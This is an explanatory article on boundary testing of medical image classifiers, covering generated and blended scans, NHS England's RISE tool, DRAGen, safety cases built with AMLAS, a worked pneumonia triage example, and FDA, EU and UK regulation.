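A generator can also learn to produce images close to a particular classifier's boundary. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues used a GAN that received the classifier's outputs during training. For each of several tasks with images of handwritten digits or clothing, they generated 15,000 images and kept those whose scores were within 0.1 of the boundary.

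On average, this filter removed 86% of the images. The remaining ones were also much less similar to real images. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the internal values that a standard network computes for them, was about 250 points higher. Part of the increase may be unavoidable, because even a perfectly realistic set of ambiguous digits would differ from a set of ordinary ones. Still, Gomes's team concluded that the generator was inefficient at producing images near the boundary. Scans have far more detail than these digits and clothes, so a generator that produces convincing ordinary scans may do worse near a medical classifier's boundary.

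### Counterfactual scans in 2026

Medical studies from 2026 generate images that change one characteristic of a scan at a time. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses a model of how characteristics such as the scanner type or the patient's recorded sex affect an image. The tester changes one characteristic, and the model produces a version of the scan that largely keeps the patient's anatomy. An earlier method, RadEdit, makes local changes to a scan from text instructions.

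The study covers chest X-rays and mammograms. Its generated images tracked the actual loss of performance on different kinds of data better than simple changes such as rotating an image or adjusting its contrast. This link to results on real images is stronger evidence than realism alone. The study aims to measure robustness, not to map the boundary between healthy and diseased scans. But if the classifier labels the original "diseased" and a version generated to imitate a new scanner "healthy", the change of scanner has moved the image across that boundary.

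*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) moves images across the classifier's boundary from healthy to diseased without a separate generative model. The method starts with an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds similar images for which it has already identified the parts that cause the classifier's answer. It inserts values from those parts into the healthy image and queries the classifier until the answer changes. The result is an image that the classifier labels diseased after a nearly minimal change.

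The study argues that an audit does not require clinically plausible images, because its purpose is to understand the classifier's decision, not the disease. This argument also supports using blends to describe a boundary. If a classifier reports disease after a tester inserts a patch that no radiologist would recognize as disease, the tester has learned something about how the classifier decides. But the result does not show how often the classifier will be wrong about patients, so predicting errors still requires plausible images or a comparison with real ones.

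Even a plausible counterfactual may not reveal what a classifier relies on. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) tests such audits on skin images from diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. It compares the audits with matched positive controls. A positive control is a case in which the tester already knows there is an effect to find. If an audit misses that effect, its finding nothing elsewhere is weak evidence that no effect exists. The study's code release includes the decision rules as the team ran them, with digital fingerprints that help others check whether the rules have changed since.

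### NHS England moves from blends to prompts

NHS England's team stopped relying on mixup because of concerns about how lifelike the blends were, which Byfield described in an interview that Qualitest recorded in July 2025. Nobody knew exactly which features a classifier used, so nobody could be sure that blending preserved them. Generating images from written prompts was also quicker and gave the team more choice over what the images showed.

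RISE (Risk-Informed Synthetic Embeddings) replaced mixup. A tester lists situations where the classifier might fail, a language model adds more and turns them into prompts, and an image generator produces the pictures. The tester then explores the classifier's predictions on an interactive plot of its internal values. The tester can switch between five ways of reducing these values to two dimensions, making it easier to notice patterns that appear in only one.

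NHS England tried RISE on a classifier that sorts images into domestic cats, domestic dogs and wildlife. The classifier was 99.8% accurate on 1,467 ordinary test images. The team generated 288 images and asked 14 volunteers to label the 148 that seemed hard. The most common human label matched the classifier's for 82% of these 148 images, and all 14 volunteers chose the same label for only 39%.

The 82% measures agreement rather than accuracy, because some of the images have no clear correct label. Five images had tied votes, with seven for wildlife and seven for a cat or dog, and the software picked one of the tied classes. Deciding these ties differently could move the agreement by about 3 percentage points in either direction. The volunteers also could not answer "other" or "several classes", so they had to put every hybrid animal into a single class.

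RISE exposed a weakness that blending would probably have missed. Byfield said that there were plenty of images of dogs with tennis balls in their mouths, and that many of the cat images close to the boundary showed a cat with a ball. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the ball with dogs. A generated image of a cat with a ball can show whether the ball matters, but blending a dog holding a ball with a cat changes the ball, the fur and the shape of the face together, so a tester cannot tell which of them matters.

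The images the team had designed to be borderline were less useful. In a trial of the tool, none of the assurance staff mentioned the hybrid animals in their feedback, but they did find two similar lion-like creatures that the classifier had labeled differently. A pair like this would be a good starting point for interpolation because the images are close together and on opposite sides of the boundary.

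However, an image generated from a prompt has no fixed position between two others, so RISE does not produce crossing points and cannot show how far a boundary has moved after an update. RISE also depends on the testers and the language model proposing the right situations, which blending does not require. A tester could combine the approaches by using RISE to find a suspicious feature and then generating a series of images in which only that feature changes.

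NHS England had tested blends on brain and breast images, but its published RISE experiment used only animals. The team chose animals because volunteers could label them and because it could not judge the quality of generated medical images without experts. In July 2025, the move to clinical images was only just starting, and Byfield had not yet seen whether the work would reveal similar weaknesses in them. The overview of the NHS England research programme describes RISE as "experimental", and the NHS England data science site still listed that programme among its current projects in March 2026.

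### What a generator can get wrong

A blend contains only what was in its source scans, but a generator can add a finding that neither scan had or leave out one that the tester asked for. If a prompt calls for an X-ray with a small lung tumour and the generator draws healthy lungs, the label "healthy" is correct, but the tester will record a missed tumour. RISE had early signs of this problem. Its language model inserted random foreign words into some prompts, so the team had to check every prompt by hand, and some users found pictures that contained no animal.

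A generator also reflects its training images. Dolezal's team trained its GAN on the same slides as its classifier, so any group of patients missing from those slides was missing from the training data of both models. Generating thousands more images would not fill that gap. A generator trained on other patients might, but its images would also reflect whatever was unusual about those patients' hospitals and scanners.

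Changes that look simple may involve several features at once. Suppose that the patients with tumours in a generator's training data were mostly old. Moving a code from "healthy" to "tumour" may then also make the patient look older. Let u be the strength of the tumour's features and v that of the features of old age, both from 0 to 1, and let the classifier's score be

g = −1 + 0.4u + 1.2v

with "tumour" as the answer above zero. If u and v rise together, the answer changes at 0.625, and the classifier seems to have detected the tumour. If only the tumour features rise, the score reaches −0.6 and the answer never changes. The signs of age alone, however, change it at about 0.83. A tester should therefore change each feature separately as well as together, and check that the generator has really kept the others constant.

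Automated checks can remove some bad images but cannot establish that the rest are realistic. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, ran generated chest X-rays through one program that judged technical quality and another that tried to detect synthetic images. When a language model picked the 20 best-looking images out of 1,000 from one generator, 17 passed the quality check, but only one of those also got past the detector.

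An image that the detector doesn't flag as synthetic isn't necessarily a fair test either, and the detector was unreliable outside the collection used to set its threshold. It flagged 110 of 2,297 real X-rays from that collection, but 568 of 957 from another. A tester who discarded every flagged image could therefore reject those that resemble scans of another hospital's patients, which are the ones needed to test for population shift. Shahriyar's team also points out that a generated image that passes both checks is still not a record of a clinical examination, so testers should label these images as synthetic wherever they store them.

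### Checking the images with clinicians

Clinicians can check whether a generated image is a plausible scan and, separately, what diagnosis it supports. Both checks are needed because a convincing scan may show the wrong disease. *Clinical Evaluation of Medical Image Synthesis* (2024) shows one way to assess plausibility. Medical experts viewed images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera, and judged whether each was real or synthetic. They also rated the difficulty of each decision, explained their reasons and assessed the image quality. Some rounds contained only real or only synthetic images, which can reveal whether an expert tends to give one answer regardless of the image.

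Experts sometimes mistake real images for synthetic ones, so the tester should mix real scans into the set and measure how often this happens. If clinicians call 30% of the generated scans fake and 25% of the real ones, the generated scans are nearly as convincing as the real ones.

For the second question, the clinicians should see neither the classifier's answer nor the origin of the image. The RISE experiment tested the effect of showing the classifier's answer to seven volunteers per image and hiding it from another seven. Excluding five ties, the two groups' most common labels differed for nine images. Volunteers disagreed among themselves about all nine anyway, and NHS England concluded that it needed a larger experiment. Doctors may respond differently from volunteers looking at animals. Byfield described research in which less experienced radiologists increasingly agreed with an AI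 tool over several months, while their senior colleagues' rate of agreement stayed stable. He also warned that clinicians who volunteer for such work probably favour the technology more than most, so a panel should vary in both experience and attitude.

Disagreement among clinicians limits how exactly they can say where a boundary should be. Lerch's team asked four radiologists to classify 210 breast ultrasound images, with different amounts of noise, as normal, benign or malignant. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at most 0.68 at any noise level and fell to 0.38 at the highest. If the radiologists used the three classes as often as they occur in the collection, a kappa of 0.68 would mean that two of them agree on about 81% of images, and a kappa of 0.38 would mean about 64%. These were real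 patients' scans with added noise, and agreement may be lower on images designed to be ambiguous.

A vote among 14 clinicians gives only a rough estimate of the share of all similar clinicians who would see a tumour. If 7 of the 14 see one, the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 77%, so the vote cannot show that the classifier's answer is wrong. If all 14 see one, the interval starts at 77%, so "healthy" is probably a mistake, provided that the clinicians also accept the image as a plausible scan. Testers should therefore report the votes, not just the most common label for each image, and allow answers such as "cannot tell" or "needs another test".

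Clinicians' time also limits how many images they can check. Having 14 readers label all 21,420 blends from the brain tumour experiment would take about 300,000 judgements. Labeling only the two blends on either side of the point where the classifier changes its answer would still take about 10,000 for the 357 pairs, and NHS England's volunteers made mistakes from fatigue with just 148 images each. A practical study would pick a few dozen pairs and show clinicians several images along each path. The tester could then compare where the classifier switches with the range in which the clinicians change their own answers. A switch well outside that range would deserve investigation, while one inside it would be no worse than the clinicians' disagreement with each other.

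## What boundary evidence can support in a safety argument

Even if clinicians agree that a classifier changes its prediction in the wrong place between two scans, a hospital still has to decide what this means for its patients. Safety engineers make such decisions with an assurance case, often called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

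### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim specific enough for evidence to support or refute, such as "This classifier detects at least 85% of pneumonias in adults at this hospital." "This classifier is safe" is too vague to test because it leaves out the patients and the task. The argument must also explain why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the test patients resemble those the hospital treats.

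Large claims need to be split into smaller ones. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show this split in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram in which claims branch until each branch ends in evidence. Assumptions and conditions have their own boxes, so a reviewer can see, for instance, that a claim covers only adults.

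Reviewers then look for reasons the argument might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. A new test result may contradict the claim. The evidence may be faulty, as when copies of training scans end up in the test set. Or the evidence may be sound but not support the claim, as when a classifier passes a test on 40-year-olds but the hospital mostly treats 80-year-olds. The developer can answer a doubt with more evidence, make the claim more modest, or record the doubt as unresolved. Boundary tests are mainly useful for raising such doubts.

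### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method for building these arguments is called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published it as Version 1, and the 2025 journal article gives a more recent account. Despite its name, the method also suits software that only advises a clinician. It has six stages:

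1. Define what the component must do to keep the whole system safe, and where people will use it.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to meet those requirements.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers have not used.
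6. Install the model in the real system, test it there and monitor it.

Boundary evidence belongs mostly in the fifth stage. Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to include an unusually large share of difficult but realistic cases, and they want people independent of the developers to collect it. They also recommend adding other kinds of verification, because tests will rarely cover every possible input.

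One of their examples is a boundary measurement, though they don't call it that. A program that detects stop signs has to work in fog, so the tester adds increasing amounts of artificial fog to the test images until the program no longer meets its requirement. In their illustration, this happens at a fog level of 0.5. If fog on the road never gets that thick, the result supports the claim that the program is robust enough. Fog level has a practical meaning that a mixing weight lacks, because no real patient is a 60/40 mix of two people.

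For some networks, a program can also prove that no alteration below a certain size changes the network's classification of a given image. That size is therefore a guaranteed minimum distance from the image to the decision boundary. Paterson and colleagues warn that such proofs take too much computing for many industrial networks, and that a mathematically convenient alteration may have no practical meaning.

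Any one test is a small part of a safety case. AMLAS calls for 34 items of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a car's emergency braking system. Some hazards are also unrelated to the predicted class. When a team applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed: the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A boundary test would not have found this, because the predicted class was correct.

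### A claim about under-represented patients

Suppose a hospital wants to use a classifier to sort chest X-rays from its emergency department. If the classifier labels an X-ray "positive" for pneumonia, a radiologist reads it within an hour. If the label is "negative", the X-ray joins a queue and may wait 48 hours, so a missed pneumonia delays treatment.

The manufacturer claims that the classifier does not systematically miss disease in under-represented patients. To make this testable, the hospital's safety team requires the classifier to detect at least 85% of pneumonias in every group that makes up less than 5% of the development data, such as people over 80.

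The manufacturer's test set contains 300 patients with pneumonia and 300 without, and the classifier labels 90% of each group correctly. Only 12 of the patients with pneumonia are over 80, and the classifier detects 11 of them (92%). The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 99.8%, so the true detection rate for patients over 80 could be 90% or much lower.

The team next runs DRAGen. The classifier labels 88% of the blends of patients without pneumonia "negative", but only 63% of the blends of patients with pneumonia "positive", so it is biased towards "negative". This counts against the claim because it suggests that errors on unfamiliar patients will tend to be missed cases. In the experiment by Burgon and colleagues, a COVID classifier with the same bias missed a larger share of infected people among unrepresented patients.

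The manufacturer can object that blending fades the signs of pneumonia. To check this, the team lowers the contrast of unblended pneumonia X-rays by the same amount. The classifier labels 20% of these "negative", compared with 10% of the original X-rays and 37% of the blends. Fading may explain part of the preference for "negative", and overlapping ribs could explain the rest. DRAGen's predictions also had mixed success in the FDA team's own experiment. The result from the blends is a good reason to test the classifier on real patients, but it does not measure how many pneumonias the classifier will miss.

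### The hazard log and the first test

A hazard log is a running record of the ways in which a system could harm someone, the measures against each one and the work still to do. The team enters the DRAGen result as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with pneumonia waits too long for treatment |
| Possible cause | The classifier labels the X-ray "negative" |
| Patients at risk | Groups with few patients in the development data, starting with people over 80 |
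| Evidence | "Negative" is the preferred class on blends; the test set has only 12 patients over 80 with pneumonia |
| Existing control | A radiologist reads every X-ray within 48 hours |
| Temporary control | Radiologists read all X-rays of people over 80 within an hour, whatever the label |
| Next step | Test the classifier on 200 people over 80 with pneumonia |
| Status | Open |

As a control, the team narrows the intended use until better evidence is available. The team chooses 200 patients because this gives a confidence interval about 10 percentage points wide if the true detection rate is near 85%. The patients come from three hospitals that supplied no development data.

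The classifier detects 156 of the 200, or 78%, with a Wilson 95% interval from 72% to 83%. The whole interval lies below 85%, so the claim fails for people over 80. This result, unlike the one from DRAGen, can go into the assurance case as a measured error rate.

The team then looks at the 44 missed pneumonias and notices that most of these patients were too ill to stand, so staff had taken their X-rays in bed with a portable machine. Such X-rays make up only 3% of the development data. To find out whether age or equipment matters more, the team tests another 100 patients, all under 80 and all with X-rays from portable machines:

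| Patients with pneumonia | Tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80, fixed machine | 110 | 11 (10%) |
| Over 80, portable machine | 90 | 33 (37%) |
| Under 80, portable machine | 100 | 35 (35%) |

When people over 80 are X-rayed on fixed machines, the classifier misses no more pneumonias than it did in the manufacturer's original test. It misses more on portable X-rays, whatever the patient's age. DRAGen had indicated the direction of the errors but not which patients they would affect. A special rule for people over 80 would have left younger patients who have portable X-rays at risk.

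### Choosing a control and testing again

The team rewrites the hazard log entry to cover portable X-rays and considers four controls.

Retraining with more portable X-rays might address the cause, but it takes time, and the existing test results would not apply to the new classifier. Excluding portable X-rays from the intended use would be simple, but then the classifier would not help find the most urgent cases among the sickest patients. Monitoring would not prevent the first missed pneumonias. The quickest remedy is to lower the threshold for portable X-rays, which the software can recognize because the image file records the type of machine.

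The team chooses the new threshold using the 190 patients with portable X-rays from the first test and a group without pneumonia. It can't use the same patients to show that the threshold works, since it chose the threshold to suit them, so it collects portable X-rays from another 200 patients with pneumonia at two more hospitals. The classifier detects pneumonia in 182 of them (91%, with an interval from 86% to 94%), so it now meets the requirement.

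The drawback is that false alarms rise from 10% to 22% of portable X-rays without pneumonia. If the hospital takes 1,000 portable X-rays a year, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, missed pneumonias fall from about 36 to 9 and false alarms rise from 90 to 198. Radiologists therefore do four additional urgent readings of X-rays without pneumonia for each pneumonia that no longer waits in the slow queue. Clinicians should decide whether that is worthwhile.

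Running DRAGen again would not be an adequate retest. With a lower threshold, the classifier would label more blends positive even if the threshold were still too high for real patients. A manufacturer could also adjust the threshold until the results on the blends looked balanced, without knowing how many cases of pneumonia the classifier would miss.

The hospital still needs to monitor the classifier, because equipment and patients change. With about 25 pneumonias on portable X-rays each quarter, it might investigate whenever the classifier misses five or more. If the detection rate stays at 91%, this rule causes a false alarm in about 7% of quarters. If the rate falls to 78%, the rule flags about two-thirds of quarters. A serious decline could therefore go unnoticed for six months, so monitoring cannot replace the test before use.

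### Finding a weakness and showing that there is none

One valid example can disprove a claim that a classifier never makes a certain mistake. If the manufacturer claims that the classifier never misses a pneumonia visible to a radiologist, a single X-ray with a clearly visible, confirmed pneumonia that the classifier labels "negative" refutes the claim. Disproving a claim about rates takes more evidence. One missed pneumonia is compatible with a detection rate of 85%, and so are 20 missed in a group of 200.

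A blend can also be a valid example if the claim is about the classifier's behavior rather than about patients. A line between two scans that crosses the decision boundary several times disproves a claim that the classifier responds consistently as one scan fades into the other. To support a claim about patients, the tester has to find similar behavior on real scans or on images that clinicians accept as realistic.

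Testing along lines or planes cannot rule out a weakness, because most of the space remains untested. If a tester finds no errors in n independent random cases, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 3/n. Applying this rule to 10,000 blends with no errors would give a limit of 0.03%, but blends that share patients are not independent, and even a correct limit would apply only to blends of those patients. For 200 randomly chosen patients with no errors, the limit is 1.5%, which is higher but more useful to the hospital because it applies to patients like those it treats.

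A mathematical proof can show that a classifier has no weakness within a defined set of alterations to the tested images, such as all brightness changes up to a certain size. It does not cover a new patient's X-ray that differs from those images in some other way.

### How boundary evidence ranks against other evidence

A prospective study is usually the strongest evidence for a claim about patients. Clinicians use the classifier on new patients, and researchers record their outcomes. In the pneumonia example, only such a study would show whether staff begin to neglect the "negative" queue because they trust the classifier. Prospective studies take a long time, though, and may include few patients from the groups that matter most.

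External validation comes next, provided that the results are broken down by patient group. It tests the classifier on existing scans from hospitals that did not supply the development data. An overall figure can hide a serious problem. Suppose an external test includes 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 950 scanned on fixed machines and 50 on portable ones. If the classifier detects 90% of the cases on fixed machines but only 64% of those on portable ones, it still detects 88.7% overall, which meets the 85% requirement.

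Subgroup results from the manufacturer's own test set rank lower, because the patients usually come from the same hospitals as the training data and the groups may be very small. But these results still come from real patients, so they deserve more weight than boundary results. For example, eight missed pneumonias in a set of twenty portable X-rays would be more worrying than any DRAGen chart.

It makes sense to run boundary tests first, because they take few resources and can suggest which patients' scans to collect. If a hospital has no scans from a certain group, a boundary test may be its only evidence about the classifier's errors on that group. An unfavorable result can then justify not using the classifier on those patients until someone has tested it on them, but a favorable result isn't enough to justify using it, because the test may have missed a problem.

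### What an outside assessor can do with labels alone

A hospital that sees only a classifier's labels can still run most of the boundary tests, though not the FDA's DRAGen program, which needs the model file. The product may return no label for a blend, for example because a quality check rejects it. The assessor should record these cases separately, since they are neither right nor wrong answers. If the quality check rejects most blends, boundary testing from outside will reveal little about the classifier.

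One of the best uses of label-only access is detecting changes in the classifier. The hospital can keep 500 blends whose labels are close to changing and run them again after every software update. Ordinary scans are less sensitive to a small shift in the boundary because most of them are further from it. If 60 of the 500 blends change from "positive" to "negative", the new version is less likely to report disease near these patients, and the hospital can recheck real scans before relying on it. If no label changes, the boundary has hardly moved at these points, but it may have moved elsewhere.

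In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will assess them. Certain changes covered by such a plan need no new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so some updates may arrive without a new regulatory review. Hospitals could use a fixed set of blends to check these updates themselves.

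### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives assessors a way to turn such findings into decisions, through an audit that developers and hospitals can carry out together. The auditors define the scope, map how the system fits into patient care, collect documents and data, test the system and then decide what to do about the risks. The tests include looking for patterns in the system's errors, comparing its results across patient groups and deliberately trying to make it fail.

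Boundary testing fits best in the part of an audit where auditors deliberately try to make the system fail. In the pneumonia example, they would record the DRAGen result as a suspected failure, "misses disease in unfamiliar patients". Looking for patterns among the 44 missed pneumonias would then lead them to the portable machines, and comparing patient groups would confirm that equipment mattered more than age.

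The audit builds on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that commonly ranks each possible failure by how serious it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to notice. A boundary test gives little information about any of these. Clinicians must judge how serious a missed pneumonia is, and only data from real patients can show how often it happens. But a wrong "negative" is serious and easy to overlook, so auditors should investigate it even when the only evidence so far comes from blended images.

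### The FDA's catalogue and draft guidance

The FDA lists DRAGen in its catalogue of regulatory science tools, under the reference number RST24AI04.01. The agency offers these tools for use where no recognized standard or formally qualified development tool exists yet, and they do not replace either. Manufacturers may use DRAGen, but the listing does not require them to. Nor does it mean that the FDA has approved a device tested with DRAGen, or that a reviewer will accept a favorable result as proof of safety. The FDA's entry supports the tool with research papers and software, but cites no device submission that used it.

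The FDA's *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity*, part of the agency's research programme, presents DRAGen as part of an effort to understand bias and measure how well AI works for different groups of patients. It calls the lack of basic methods for this a major gap. DRAGen is an attempt to fill that gap, so manufacturers should not treat it as an established test that a device can pass or fail.

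The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software is still a draft from January 2025. The agency put it on the second-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not binding rules, so it will not make boundary testing compulsory. A manufacturer that wants to rely on boundary evidence should ask the agency about it before submitting a device.

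The usual route to the US market also allows such evidence but does not require it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, including in performance tests. Comparing decision boundaries could reveal differences between two equally accurate devices, but it would not show which is safer for patients.

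### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and the instructions for use must state their accuracy. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause mistakes, including adversarial examples. It does not mention decision boundaries. Testing a classifier with adversarial examples is therefore closer to what the Act describes than testing it with blends of patients' scans, although a manufacturer could include both kinds of test in its technical documentation.

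The Act originally set August 2027 as the date for these duties to apply to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Manufacturers should check which date is in force before planning their testing.

### UK device rules and NHS standards

In the UK, manufacturers already have to deal with the problem that DRAGen addresses. In a response reproduced in the British Orthopaedic Association's *Reference Materials and NICE*, the government accepts that manufacturers should provide evidence that they have evaluated and reduced the risks of bias and of poor performance on new patients. It says the general requirements of the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover both risks, and adds that AI devices may be more sensitive than others to local differences in equipment and patients. The response leaves the choice of test to the manufacturer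 and does not mention boundary testing.

The NHS in England has two clinical risk standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that put a product into use. Both require a hazard log, a safety case report and a suitably qualified clinician who takes responsibility for clinical safety. The 2018 versions cover health IT in general and do not prescribe tests for image classifiers, so they neither require boundary evidence nor rule it out. For the pneumonia classifier, the manufacturer could record the preferred class in its hazard log under DCB0129. The hospital would add local risks under DCB0160, such as those from its many portable X-rays. Paterson and colleagues also point to NHS guidance on applying AMLAS in healthcare, which would help a manufacturer build the machine learning part of its safety case.

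NHS England's work on boundary analysis is research and does not create a requirement either. It grew out of a small team called INSTANT, which began by asking whether existing methods for testing IT systems would work for AI. The National Innovation Centre for Data's *Providing a foundation for AI assurance in public sector healthcare* reports Byfield as saying that the team was surprised to find "a significant gap" in the testing and assurance of AI. The team developed an assurance framework and trained more than fifty colleagues, but at that point it had assured only a few AI systems and was still piloting the framework on clinical models.

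The research now belongs to the NHS AI Quality Community of Practice, a network that advises staff across the NHS. NHS England states that the network is "not an assurance function itself". The network can help a hospital test a classifier, but the hospital can't treat its advice as approval of the product.

### The UK commission on AI in healthcare

UK rules may change following the recommendations that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published in September 2026. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the commission as an independent adviser. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, co-wrote *The medical algorithmic audit*.

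The commission wants new AI models to start under close supervision and to receive fuller authorization once they have been shown to work safely. The MHRA's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display. The commission also recommends monitoring devices throughout their working life and giving the regulator stronger powers. These recommendations are not yet binding because the government has not responded to them.

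Neither the announcement nor *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a longer summary by the health technology news site HTN, mentions boundary testing. But according to the summary, the commission treats health equity as a critical part of safety and wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's duties for controlling risk. A hospital could use such a contract to secure notice of every software update and permission to run its own test images.

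Boundary tests could also help hospitals plan the supervised period. For example, if "negative" is a classifier's preferred class, the hospital could have radiologists reread a random sample of "negative" X-rays soon after the classifier labels them, because checking only the "positive" X-rays would never reveal a missed pneumonia. The radiologists could also reread extra "negative" cases from patient groups that were rare in the development data.
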